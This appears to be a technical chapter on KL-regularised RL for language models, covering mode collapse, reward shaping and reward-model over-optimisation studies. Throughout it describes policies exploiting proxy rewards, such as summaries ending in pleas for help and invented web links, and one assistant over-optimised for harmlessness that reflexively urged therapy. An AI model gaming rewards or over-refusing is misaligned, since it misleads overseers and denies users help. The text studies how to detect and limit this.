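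Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse, because the optimum is then a full distribution instead of a single response. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show that this distribution can still be close to collapsed. Take two responses that the reference model is equally likely to write, with rewards that differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the optimum makes the better response exp(0.1/0.001) = e^100 times as likely as the worse one, which they give as 2.6 × 10^43. The worse response still has a positive probability, but in practice the model will almost never produce it.

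The calculation assumes equal reference probabilities. Two long responses can easily differ by tens of nats under the reference model, which would offset part of the 100. Even so, a reward difference that a human reader might not notice can outweigh almost any difference in reference probability.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which response wins. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues set up two groups of good outputs. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log probability of about −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of about −5.95. The two are equally likely when

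β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

Above this value, the optimal policy favours the more familiar output, and below it, the one with the higher reward. The simulated policies switched to the higher-reward output between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. The same formula applies whether or not the higher reward is deserved, and in the three-response example it gives β ≈ 0.29 as the point where the exploit overtakes the good answer.

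Equal rewards are common when an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward term then cancels out of the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct answers. If one correct solution is 15 times as likely as another in the reference model, it is still 15 times as likely in the optimum, and lowering β doesn't change that. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes the formula for the optimum, but two responses with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio.

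### Rewarding variety

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. It sets a threshold for a good response and picks an anchor z, the good response in the current batch that the reference model finds most likely. Every response above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Rarer responses receive a larger bonus. In the tilted distribution, the bonus exactly cancels the response's reference probability, so every good response has the same weight, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β). Responses below the threshold keep their original reward.

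In the first test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the usual objective, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, mostly 1, which the starting model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

The second test used Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions. Ordinary training used RLOO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and MARA changed only the reward.

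| Training | Reward used in training | Reward from a second model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| RLOO with MARA | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| RLOO with MARA, KL reversed | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA lost very little training reward and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. The evidence on diversity is less convincing. The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the version with the reversed KL divergence clearly beats plain RLOO, and semantic diversity stayed below the untrained model's in every case. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA raised the average number of unique high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12%, but a coarser measure of their diversity did not improve consistently.

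MARA also relies on the proxy to identify good responses. In the three-response example with the threshold at 1, the exploit counts as good and receives the rarity bonus. At 1/β = 2, MARA would raise the exploit's share from 4.5% to 46% and lower mean gold reward from 1.42 to −1.39. At 1/β = 4, MARA would help by reducing the exploit's share from 75% to 50%, equal to the good answer's share.

The opposite change adds the reference log probability to the reward instead of subtracting it. Wang and colleagues show that this raises the reference probabilities to a power. Adding β log π_ref(y), for instance, squares them. At 1/β = 3, the exploit's share falls from 28% to 0.03%, and mean gold reward rises from −0.01 to 1.66. But two equally good answers that started at 15 to 1 would now be at 225 to 1. Both formulas depend only on reward and reference probability, so neither distinguishes a rare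 good idea from a rare exploit. The exploit also still overtakes the good answer, though at 1/β = 6.9 instead of 3.5.

An entropy bonus is a more familiar way to encourage variety. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum when the objective includes both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus with weight η. It is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η))

An entropy bonus weakens the reward and flattens the reference distribution. With no KL penalty, β is zero and the reference model drops out of the formula, leaving exp(r(y)/η). The optimum then favours every high-scoring string, whether or not it resembles language. This explains the slightly varied gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got when they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus.

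### Which reward changes leave the optimum alone?

The log-ratio formula implies that a change to the reward affects the optimum only if it changes the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore does not change the optimum.

The potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues pass this test. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, which for a language model is the prompt plus the text so far. After each token, the model receives the change in potential. Over a whole response these rewards add up to

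[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. If every finished response has zero potential, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels in the tilted distribution too, so the guarantee also holds with a KL penalty.

The potential must be zero for finished responses. Suppose that, until the response ends, the potential is 0.001 times the number of tokens written. The model gains 0.001 with each token, but when it ends a 200-token response, the potential drops to zero and it loses the 0.2 it gained. Without that drop, this would be an ordinary length bonus. At β = 0.05, the value in the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, a response that is 100 tokens longer would get an extra 0.1/0.05 = 2 nats, which multiplies its probability relative to the shorter one by 7.4.

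In the same way, a bonus of b for the right format multiplies the odds of a correctly formatted response over a badly formatted one by exp(b/β). The bonus cancels among correctly formatted responses, so it can't improve their content. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that giving agents a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes or delay finishing the task. A reward ceiling also changes the optimum.

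Potential-based rewards can speed up learning without changing its goal. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how much text remains to be written, and they suggest using its predictions as a potential. A policy would then get feedback at each token on whether it was getting closer to finishing, but the final objective would not favour short answers. They did not train a policy this way. They also note that the predictor has to stay fixed during training, because the guarantee that the goal is unchanged does not directly apply if the potential changes.

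Common training algorithms can also weaken the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) adds a potential difference to the reward for models that use tools, but it trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rescales each reward relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. *TACO* applies the potential-based term at the level of whole responses, and describes its theory as an argument for the form of the reward, not a guarantee for the full method.

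### What a training run reaches

The analysis above describes the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish having the wrong target distribution from failing to reach a good one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that following the gradient of the objective is the same as reducing KL(π‖π*), so training moves towards the tilted distribution. How far it gets depends partly on what the policy samples.

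Limited sampling can protect against exploits. If the reference model writes an exploit once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Soft best-of-n, which Wang and colleagues build on, works like best-of-n but picks one of the n responses at random, with weights exp(r/β). It approaches the tilted distribution as n grows. With n = 16, the exploit in the table appears among the candidates only 0.16% of the time, so it can't be chosen more often than that, even at 1/β = 4, where the tilted distribution gives it a 75% probability. The protection is weaker in reinforcement learning, because an exploit that turns up once becomes more likely to turn up again.

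A real training run can end up less diverse than the optimum. This probably happened in the 1-or-2 experiment. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between them, but nearly every run ended with only one. Unless the starting model already very strongly favoured one number, something in the training process caused this loss of diversity.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such mechanism. They analyse an idealised policy that follows the exact gradient of expected reward, without a KL penalty. The log ratio of two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

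p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. The first gets an update of 0.06 and the second 0.03, and the gap between them widens even though they are equally good. The drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because the advantages shrink towards zero. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's, but only weakly when β is small.

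One remedy is to divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the batch. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered all four.

Random sampling can reduce variety even when every response gets the same reward. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, studied a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples in this setting. To a first approximation, no response's probability changes on average. But each batch contains some responses more often than expected, the model shifts towards them, and the next batch comes from the shifted model. The researchers proved that expected entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, falls if entropy is a concave function along each update, though any single step can still raise entropy.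 They expected the same long-run decline when every response received a reward of −1, and observed it in their experiments.

Some training methods also replace the reference model with the current policy during training. Each round multiplies the current distribution by another factor of exp(r/β), so K rounds tilt the original reference model by exp(K·r/β), as if β had been K times smaller. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes this build-up in diffusion models and warns that it can amplify reward hacking unless something ties the policy to the original reference. In the three-response example, one round at 1/β = 1 raises gold reward from 0.20 to 0.88. Four rounds at the same setting give the last row of the table, where three-quarters of the responses are exploits.

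## How far can a model move from its starting point before quality falls?

In the three-response example, gold reward peaks when the policy is about 1.6 nats from the reference model. For real text, researchers have to train policies to many distances and measure quality at each one. They usually find, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* teaches, that optimising the proxy improves the true objective early in training and then makes it worse. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall in detail and fit formulas to it.

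### A reward model in place of the labellers

Measuring the curve with human labellers would take a huge number of comparisons, because neighbouring policies differ only slightly in quality. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. In each pair of responses, the one the gold model scored higher counted as preferred. Real labellers are less consistent. The researchers also tried labels with some randomness, but the results were noisier.

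The researchers held back a tenth of the 100,000 pairs for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two smaller proxies because these did little better than chance. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and it answered a broad range of written instructions. They optimised it against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation better than the starting policy's average.

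One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n chose these answers:

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
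| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, but with thirty, a worse answer had a higher proxy score and was chosen instead. The gold scores aren't reliable either, since the pothole answer scores higher than the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions don't follow a clean trend, which appears only in averages over many questions.

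### The two fitted curves

The formulas use d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the average gold score is

d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning it is

d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b must be fitted separately for each method and each proxy, so the value of a for best-of-n does not apply to reinforcement learning. In both formulas, a larger a means faster gains and a larger b means the gains run out sooner.

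For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The score peaks there at a²/(4b), with a KL divergence of a²/(4b²). (One caption in the study gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The score falls back to zero at d = a/b, where d is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is therefore four times as large.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far as the peak in d and e² (about 7.4) times as far in KL.

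If we measure KL relative to the peak, each curve has the same shape whatever its constants are:

| KL relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 75% | 85% |
| ½ | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are quite flat near the top, so missing the peak by a factor of two in either direction lowers quality only slightly. Stopping too early lowers it less than stopping too late.

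With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 147 responses. The best of 16 gets 90% of the peak gain, the best of 1,000 gets 95%, and the best of 60,000 gets 66%. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million responses per prompt, so the amount of sampling required limits the damage.

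Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d, the square root of KL, grows in proportion to the steps. If that continued, a run whose quality peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

### Why the square root of KL?

The square root comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Bai, Jones and colleagues trained Anthropic's early assistants and noticed that reward rises roughly linearly with √KL for much of training.

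They explain this by considering a small change to the policy. The average reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, because nobody had optimised the starting model for this reward and there is no reason for it to be at a maximum. The KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows with the square of the change. In the two-summary example, raising A's share from 50% to 60% produces a KL of 0.020 nats, and raising it to 70% produces 0.082. Doubling the shift doubles the gain in reward but roughly quadruples the KL, so the gain is proportional to √KL.

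An argument about small changes works even when the divergence is tens of nats, which is a little surprising. One likely reason is that the divergence is spread over many tokens, so the probabilities at each token change only slightly.

Bai and colleagues also guessed that the straight line might be an upper bound on the reward that a policy can reach at a given KL. This is true if rewards on the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The tilted distribution then raises the mean reward by exactly σ√(2·KL), the largest gain possible at that KL.

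The proxy reward follows a straight line, and the gold score bends away from it. Gao and colleagues attribute their two constants to separate causes. They think a is smaller than the proxy's slope because of random errors, like the independent noise described earlier, which slow the gain in gold reward without reversing it. They attribute b mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This interpretation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing one kind of error at a time.

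### How well do the formulas predict?

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted new gold scores well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. However, the test is less demanding than the 60-fold increase in n suggests, because d, the square root of the KL divergence, rises only from 2.4 to 3.2.

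The reinforcement learning formula had no such test. The researchers checked that a curve fitted to the early part of a run extrapolates to the later part, but they had already seen the later parts when they chose the formula. The formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed that problem, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of d, but the best fits had such small exponents that the curve was nearly logarithmic.

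They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It looks almost straight when plotted against d, but a straight line predicts it badly. A developer therefore can't use these formulas to find the peak from the proxy score alone, and needs gold scores from at least part of the curve.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and both constants changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy, while b shrank as the proxy grew. Because the peak's location depends on exp(a/b), a small change in b shifts it a lot. If the peak is at 25 nats, reducing b by 10% moves it to about 45 nats and raises the peak gold score by 20%.

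More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of how they reached that error, but found only weak evidence for this.

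The policy's size mattered surprisingly little, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's flaws sooner. The researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using a 12-million-parameter proxy and then a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also warn that these patterns could break for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which they considered their own models too weak to do.

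### Why nats don't carry over between methods

Quality peaks at a far higher KL under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, and then falls much more slowly as KL increases. Reinforcement learning keeps changing a policy that it has already changed, and some of those changes add KL without affecting the reward. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a phrase that the reference model uses 1% of the time, and is otherwise unchanged. Its KL from the reference model is then log 100 = 4.6 nats, more than it takes to reach the peak in the best-of-n example, even if the phrase makes no difference to quality.

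Gao and colleagues note that very small changes to a model can matter a lot if they are the right ones, so a low KL does not guarantee safety. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two scores at first but went on to reach a higher gold score.

All these results measure quality with the gold reward model, which has the same basic design as the proxies and supplied the labels they learned from. If the gold model overrates confident nonsense, a policy can exploit that without any fall in the gold score. The study also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want, which the researchers call its main limitation. For both reasons, quality as people see it may peak earlier than the gold score does.

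### Human judges

Stiennon and colleagues had already found that quality rises and then falls when humans judge it. They trained summarisation policies against an early reward model, using a range of β values to reach different distances from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with their preferences, so higher-scoring policies tended to be worse. The angry summaries at 250 nats are from this experiment.

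Those summaries ended in pleas for help, and a test of the project's main reward models suggests why. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the version with the added question about 66% of the time, compared with about 25% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters. If the early reward model had the same bias as the smaller one, hard optimisation would have amplified it.

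The peak also depends on the proxy when people judge the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic score for word overlap with a reference summary, using best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples (6.6 nats of KL divergence). Labellers' preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when ROUGE selected the summaries.

Agreement between the reward model and labellers is hard to use as an early warning of reward hacking, because it can fall for other reasons. The larger reward model agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time on summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and 62.3% on summaries from the trained policy. Labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from about 71% to 60%, perhaps because good summaries are harder to tell apart. The reward model's lower figure therefore doesn't show that the policy had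 begun to exploit it.

Human preference reflects what developers want more closely than a gold reward model's score does, but still imperfectly. Labellers agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time. They also tended to favour longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the final policies' preference rate by about 5 points. The over-optimisation curve comes from one early reward model and one task, writing summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

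### Two reward models from split data

Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in dialogue without collecting new human judgments. They trained separate reward models on two halves of their preference data, optimised a policy against one, and scored its responses with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher average score, which suggests that the policy had started to exploit errors specific to that model.

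Larger reward models were more robust. When the researchers trained each policy against a reward model of the same size, the policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

The held-out score can keep rising more slowly than the other score, so a gap between the two doesn't mean that quality is falling. The method can also miss problems, because both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers and both reward models could learn the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues say the experiments are not conclusive for this reason. For example, crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, so a policy that invented links could score well with both reward models.

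They also asked crowdworkers to compare policies from different points in training. The policies improved a lot, but the ratings didn't match the reward model's predictions. The researchers attributed much of this apparent failure to the policy moving away from the kinds of responses in the preference data.

They addressed this by collecting new comparisons with the latest policies roughly every week and retraining both the reward model and the policy. In a controlled test, they kept the total at about 44,000 comparisons but drew only a third from the original models, a third from best-of-n selection and a third from recently trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on data from the original models.

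Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much such rounds could help. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with the same constants every time and distances that simply add up, the total gold score is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With k rounds, the peak is k times as far away in d and k times as high. Two rounds would double the best possible gain, which seems optimistic. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short, and they didn't run the experiment.

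### Training without a separate reward model

If errors in the reward model cause the decline, one might hope to avoid it by not having a reward model. DPO, the method used in the clinical-notes experiment, does without one by solving the tilted distribution's formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

β log Z cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so the policy's log ratios can be used as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training adjusts the policy until these scores match the preferences in the data. This requires no reinforcement learning, and the policy doesn't write any responses during training.

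Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They compared DPO with two variants, IPO and SLiC. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected response widens, while IPO's is lowest at a fixed gap and SLiC's stops falling once the gap is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, using about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with human-written ones.

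The win rate rose and then fell with KL under all three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC). At low values of β, many runs peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and with the largest model it showed little or none. The researchers saw the same trend for DPO and SLiC when they trained a different model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between runs may be noise. The evidence for the hump is that it recurs across many runs. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fits about equally well, so these data give no reason to prefer the formula with the logarithm.

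Model size mattered much more than it did in Gao and colleagues' work. The smallest Pythia model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The results may be compatible, because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model. A small policy is therefore a small reward model, and small reward models also did badly in the other experiments.

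Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data that constrain the policy only weakly. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when those two are equally likely, but it doesn't depend on the probability of the third. A policy that writes the third response 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time therefore has the same loss as the reference model, although nobody has judged the third response. In a small artificial task with one comparison, all three methods shifted probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

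Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the objective for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The penalty raised length-adjusted win rates, yet over part of the KL range the model did worse than the one trained with the standard objective, so these models must exploit something besides length. Length still matters, especially for weak models, where it explained much more of the variation in the policy's implied rewards.

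The decline didn't show up in the usual training statistics. Among models of the same size, the win rate wasn't clearly related to the training loss or to how accurately the implied rewards picked the preferred response. Developers would have to check the outputs to detect the decline. The experiment used GPT-4 for this, but a judge model can be biased, and a win rate against one human-written summary doesn't show whether the model's summary is accurate.

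### Is there a safe number of nats?

These studies don't support a general limit on KL. Even with a single training method, KL depends on the length of the response, because it adds up over tokens. If the 250-nat policy of Stiennon and colleagues used all 48 tokens it was allowed, it moved by about 5 nats per token, whereas 250 nats over a 1,000-token answer would be only 0.25 nats per token. The dialogue policies of Bai and colleagues usually stayed below 100 nats, but the KL penalty did little to keep them there, because with β = 0.001 even 100 nats would have lowered the reward by only 0.1 points.

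A single policy can be past the peak on some prompts and short of it on others. At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues trained one policy to be both helpful and harmless. It began giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the preference data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the normal range. They concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Stopping training earlier would have reduced the over-optimisation for harmlessness but left the policy even less optimised for helpfulness. They partly fixed the imbalance by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help.

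## What moves the turning point?

Gold reward peaks at a different KL for every proxy. The simplest factor to vary is the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues varied it but found no clean formula for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

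### Picking the best of many draws

Suppose the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of 10 draws is 1.54σ above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51σ above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24σ above. For large m, the best of m draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

A developer cannot see the gold rewards and has only comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only some fraction p of those are sensible answers to a given prompt. Even if the comparisons revealed everything about these responses, no policy could do better than always choosing the best of roughly 2pM candidates. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

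σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof gives two limits. The limit from KL starts with an inequality that holds for any positive t: the policy's average of t × (reward − mean) is at most its KL divergence, K, plus the logarithm of the reference model's average of exp(t × (reward − mean)). The reference model's choices are independent of the rewards, so for normally distributed rewards that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

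The limit from the data depends on which responses appear in the comparisons. A response that appears in none of them has an expected reward equal to the mean, whatever the labels are, so choosing it gains nothing. All of the gain therefore comes from relevant responses that do appear. A similar calculation shows that the expected reward of the best one is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

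Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this ceiling by comparing every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the set would have about 775 responses. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so for large budgets the guaranteed gain is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of at most √2. A knockout tournament would find the best of m responses with only m − 1 comparisons, but it uses earlier results to choose later pairs, and the model requires all pairs to be fixed in advance.

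Labelling mistakes lower the guaranteed gain but don't change how it grows. In the full ranking, each response is compared with hundreds of others, so random mistakes largely average out.

The theorem explains why gold reward stops rising but not why it falls. Its construction sets the proxy to each response's expected gold reward given the data. Average proxy reward and average gold reward are then equal, so a larger KL budget can never lower the gold reward. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy is worse than this ideal, for example if it gives some kinds of responses high scores with little data to support them.

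### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels, varying the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model. They applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

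For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten dataset sizes. A line in log M explained 99.0%, a line in √M 80.3%, and a line in M 57.1%. When the researchers added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M (95.4% against 95.1%). For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √log M predicted significantly better than log M. The peaks clearly do not grow in proportion to M or √M, but ten points on a smooth curve are barely enough to distinguish log M from √log M.

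The gold rewards in the experiment were not normally distributed. They were skewed towards low scores in the four prompts that the researchers examined, so the formula seems to tolerate some departure from its assumptions.

A more serious limitation is that the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement could come from the greater variety of prompts, and a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

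The study also did not train any policies. It used best-of-n sampling and approximated the tilted distribution by reweighting the 8,192 responses to each prompt. Best-of-8,192 is 8.0 nats from the reference model, and reweighting 8,192 equally likely responses can move at most log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. The policies of Stiennon and colleagues and of Bai and colleagues moved much further.

### How much does ten times more data help?

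Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify log 10 ≈ 2.3 more nats, whatever the value of p. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1 for large n, so 2.3 more nats means drawing ten times as many samples.

The height of the peak also grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. √log M is 2.53 at 600 comparisons, 2.95 at 6,000 and 3.32 at 60,000. If the fitted line is right, the peak rises 13% less between 6,000 and 60,000 comparisons than it does between 600 and 6,000, even though the second step adds ten times as many comparisons.

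The advice about the KL budget is less well supported than the formula for peak gold reward, because the researchers fitted only the height of the peak and not the n at which it occurred. It is also unclear what 2.3 nats would mean in reinforcement learning, where a policy can use several nats on changes that don't affect the reward.

### Locating the peak

A developer who has a proxy can look for its turning point directly. Khalaf and colleagues compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. Best-of-n similarly tends to pick responses the proxy overrates, and this gets worse as n grows.

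They state a theorem that expected gold reward has at most one turning point as n increases, if the gold reward is bounded. The theorem also covers other selection methods controlled by a single number, if raising that number consistently shifts probability towards higher proxy scores. Expected gold reward can therefore only rise and then fall, or follow one of the three other patterns mentioned earlier. It rises and then falls when the proxy is right about most responses but wrong about the highest-scoring ones. In the opposite case, it falls and then recovers, which they call "reward grokking".

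The theorem is too broad as stated. Rank all responses by proxy score, and suppose that gold reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th percentile, and 0 everywhere else. Expected gold reward under best-of-n is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.99 at n = 5,000, so it turns twice. The proof treats a function as fixed although it changes with n. The conclusion still holds if gold reward turns at most once when plotted against proxy percentile. That assumption is often reasonable, but a developer who sees quality fall can't be certain it will never recover. The riddle about holes in the previous section had a similar pattern.

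Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, starts from a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u. A small increase in n changes the best-of-n density, n·u^(n−1), in proportion to

u^(n−1) (1 + n log u)

This is positive above the percentile exp(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 10 the boundary is 0.905, so a slightly larger n makes the top 9.5% of responses more likely and all the others less likely. Gold reward peaks where the gain from the top group offsets the loss from the rest. HedgeTune estimates this balance from the scored responses and solves for n with a root-finding method such as bisection. For soft best-of-n, it solves for the reward strength at which the covariance between gold reward and proxy percentile is zero. The same condition located the peak in the three-response example, but with raw scores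 instead of percentiles.

HedgeTune also works with Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that Khalaf and colleagues introduced. This method draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones, with mean μ, and keeps the response with the highest proxy score. The resulting distribution closely approximates the tilted distribution for a reward equal to the percentile. A developer can therefore approximate the optimum of KL-regularised training and adjust μ without training a new policy for every setting.

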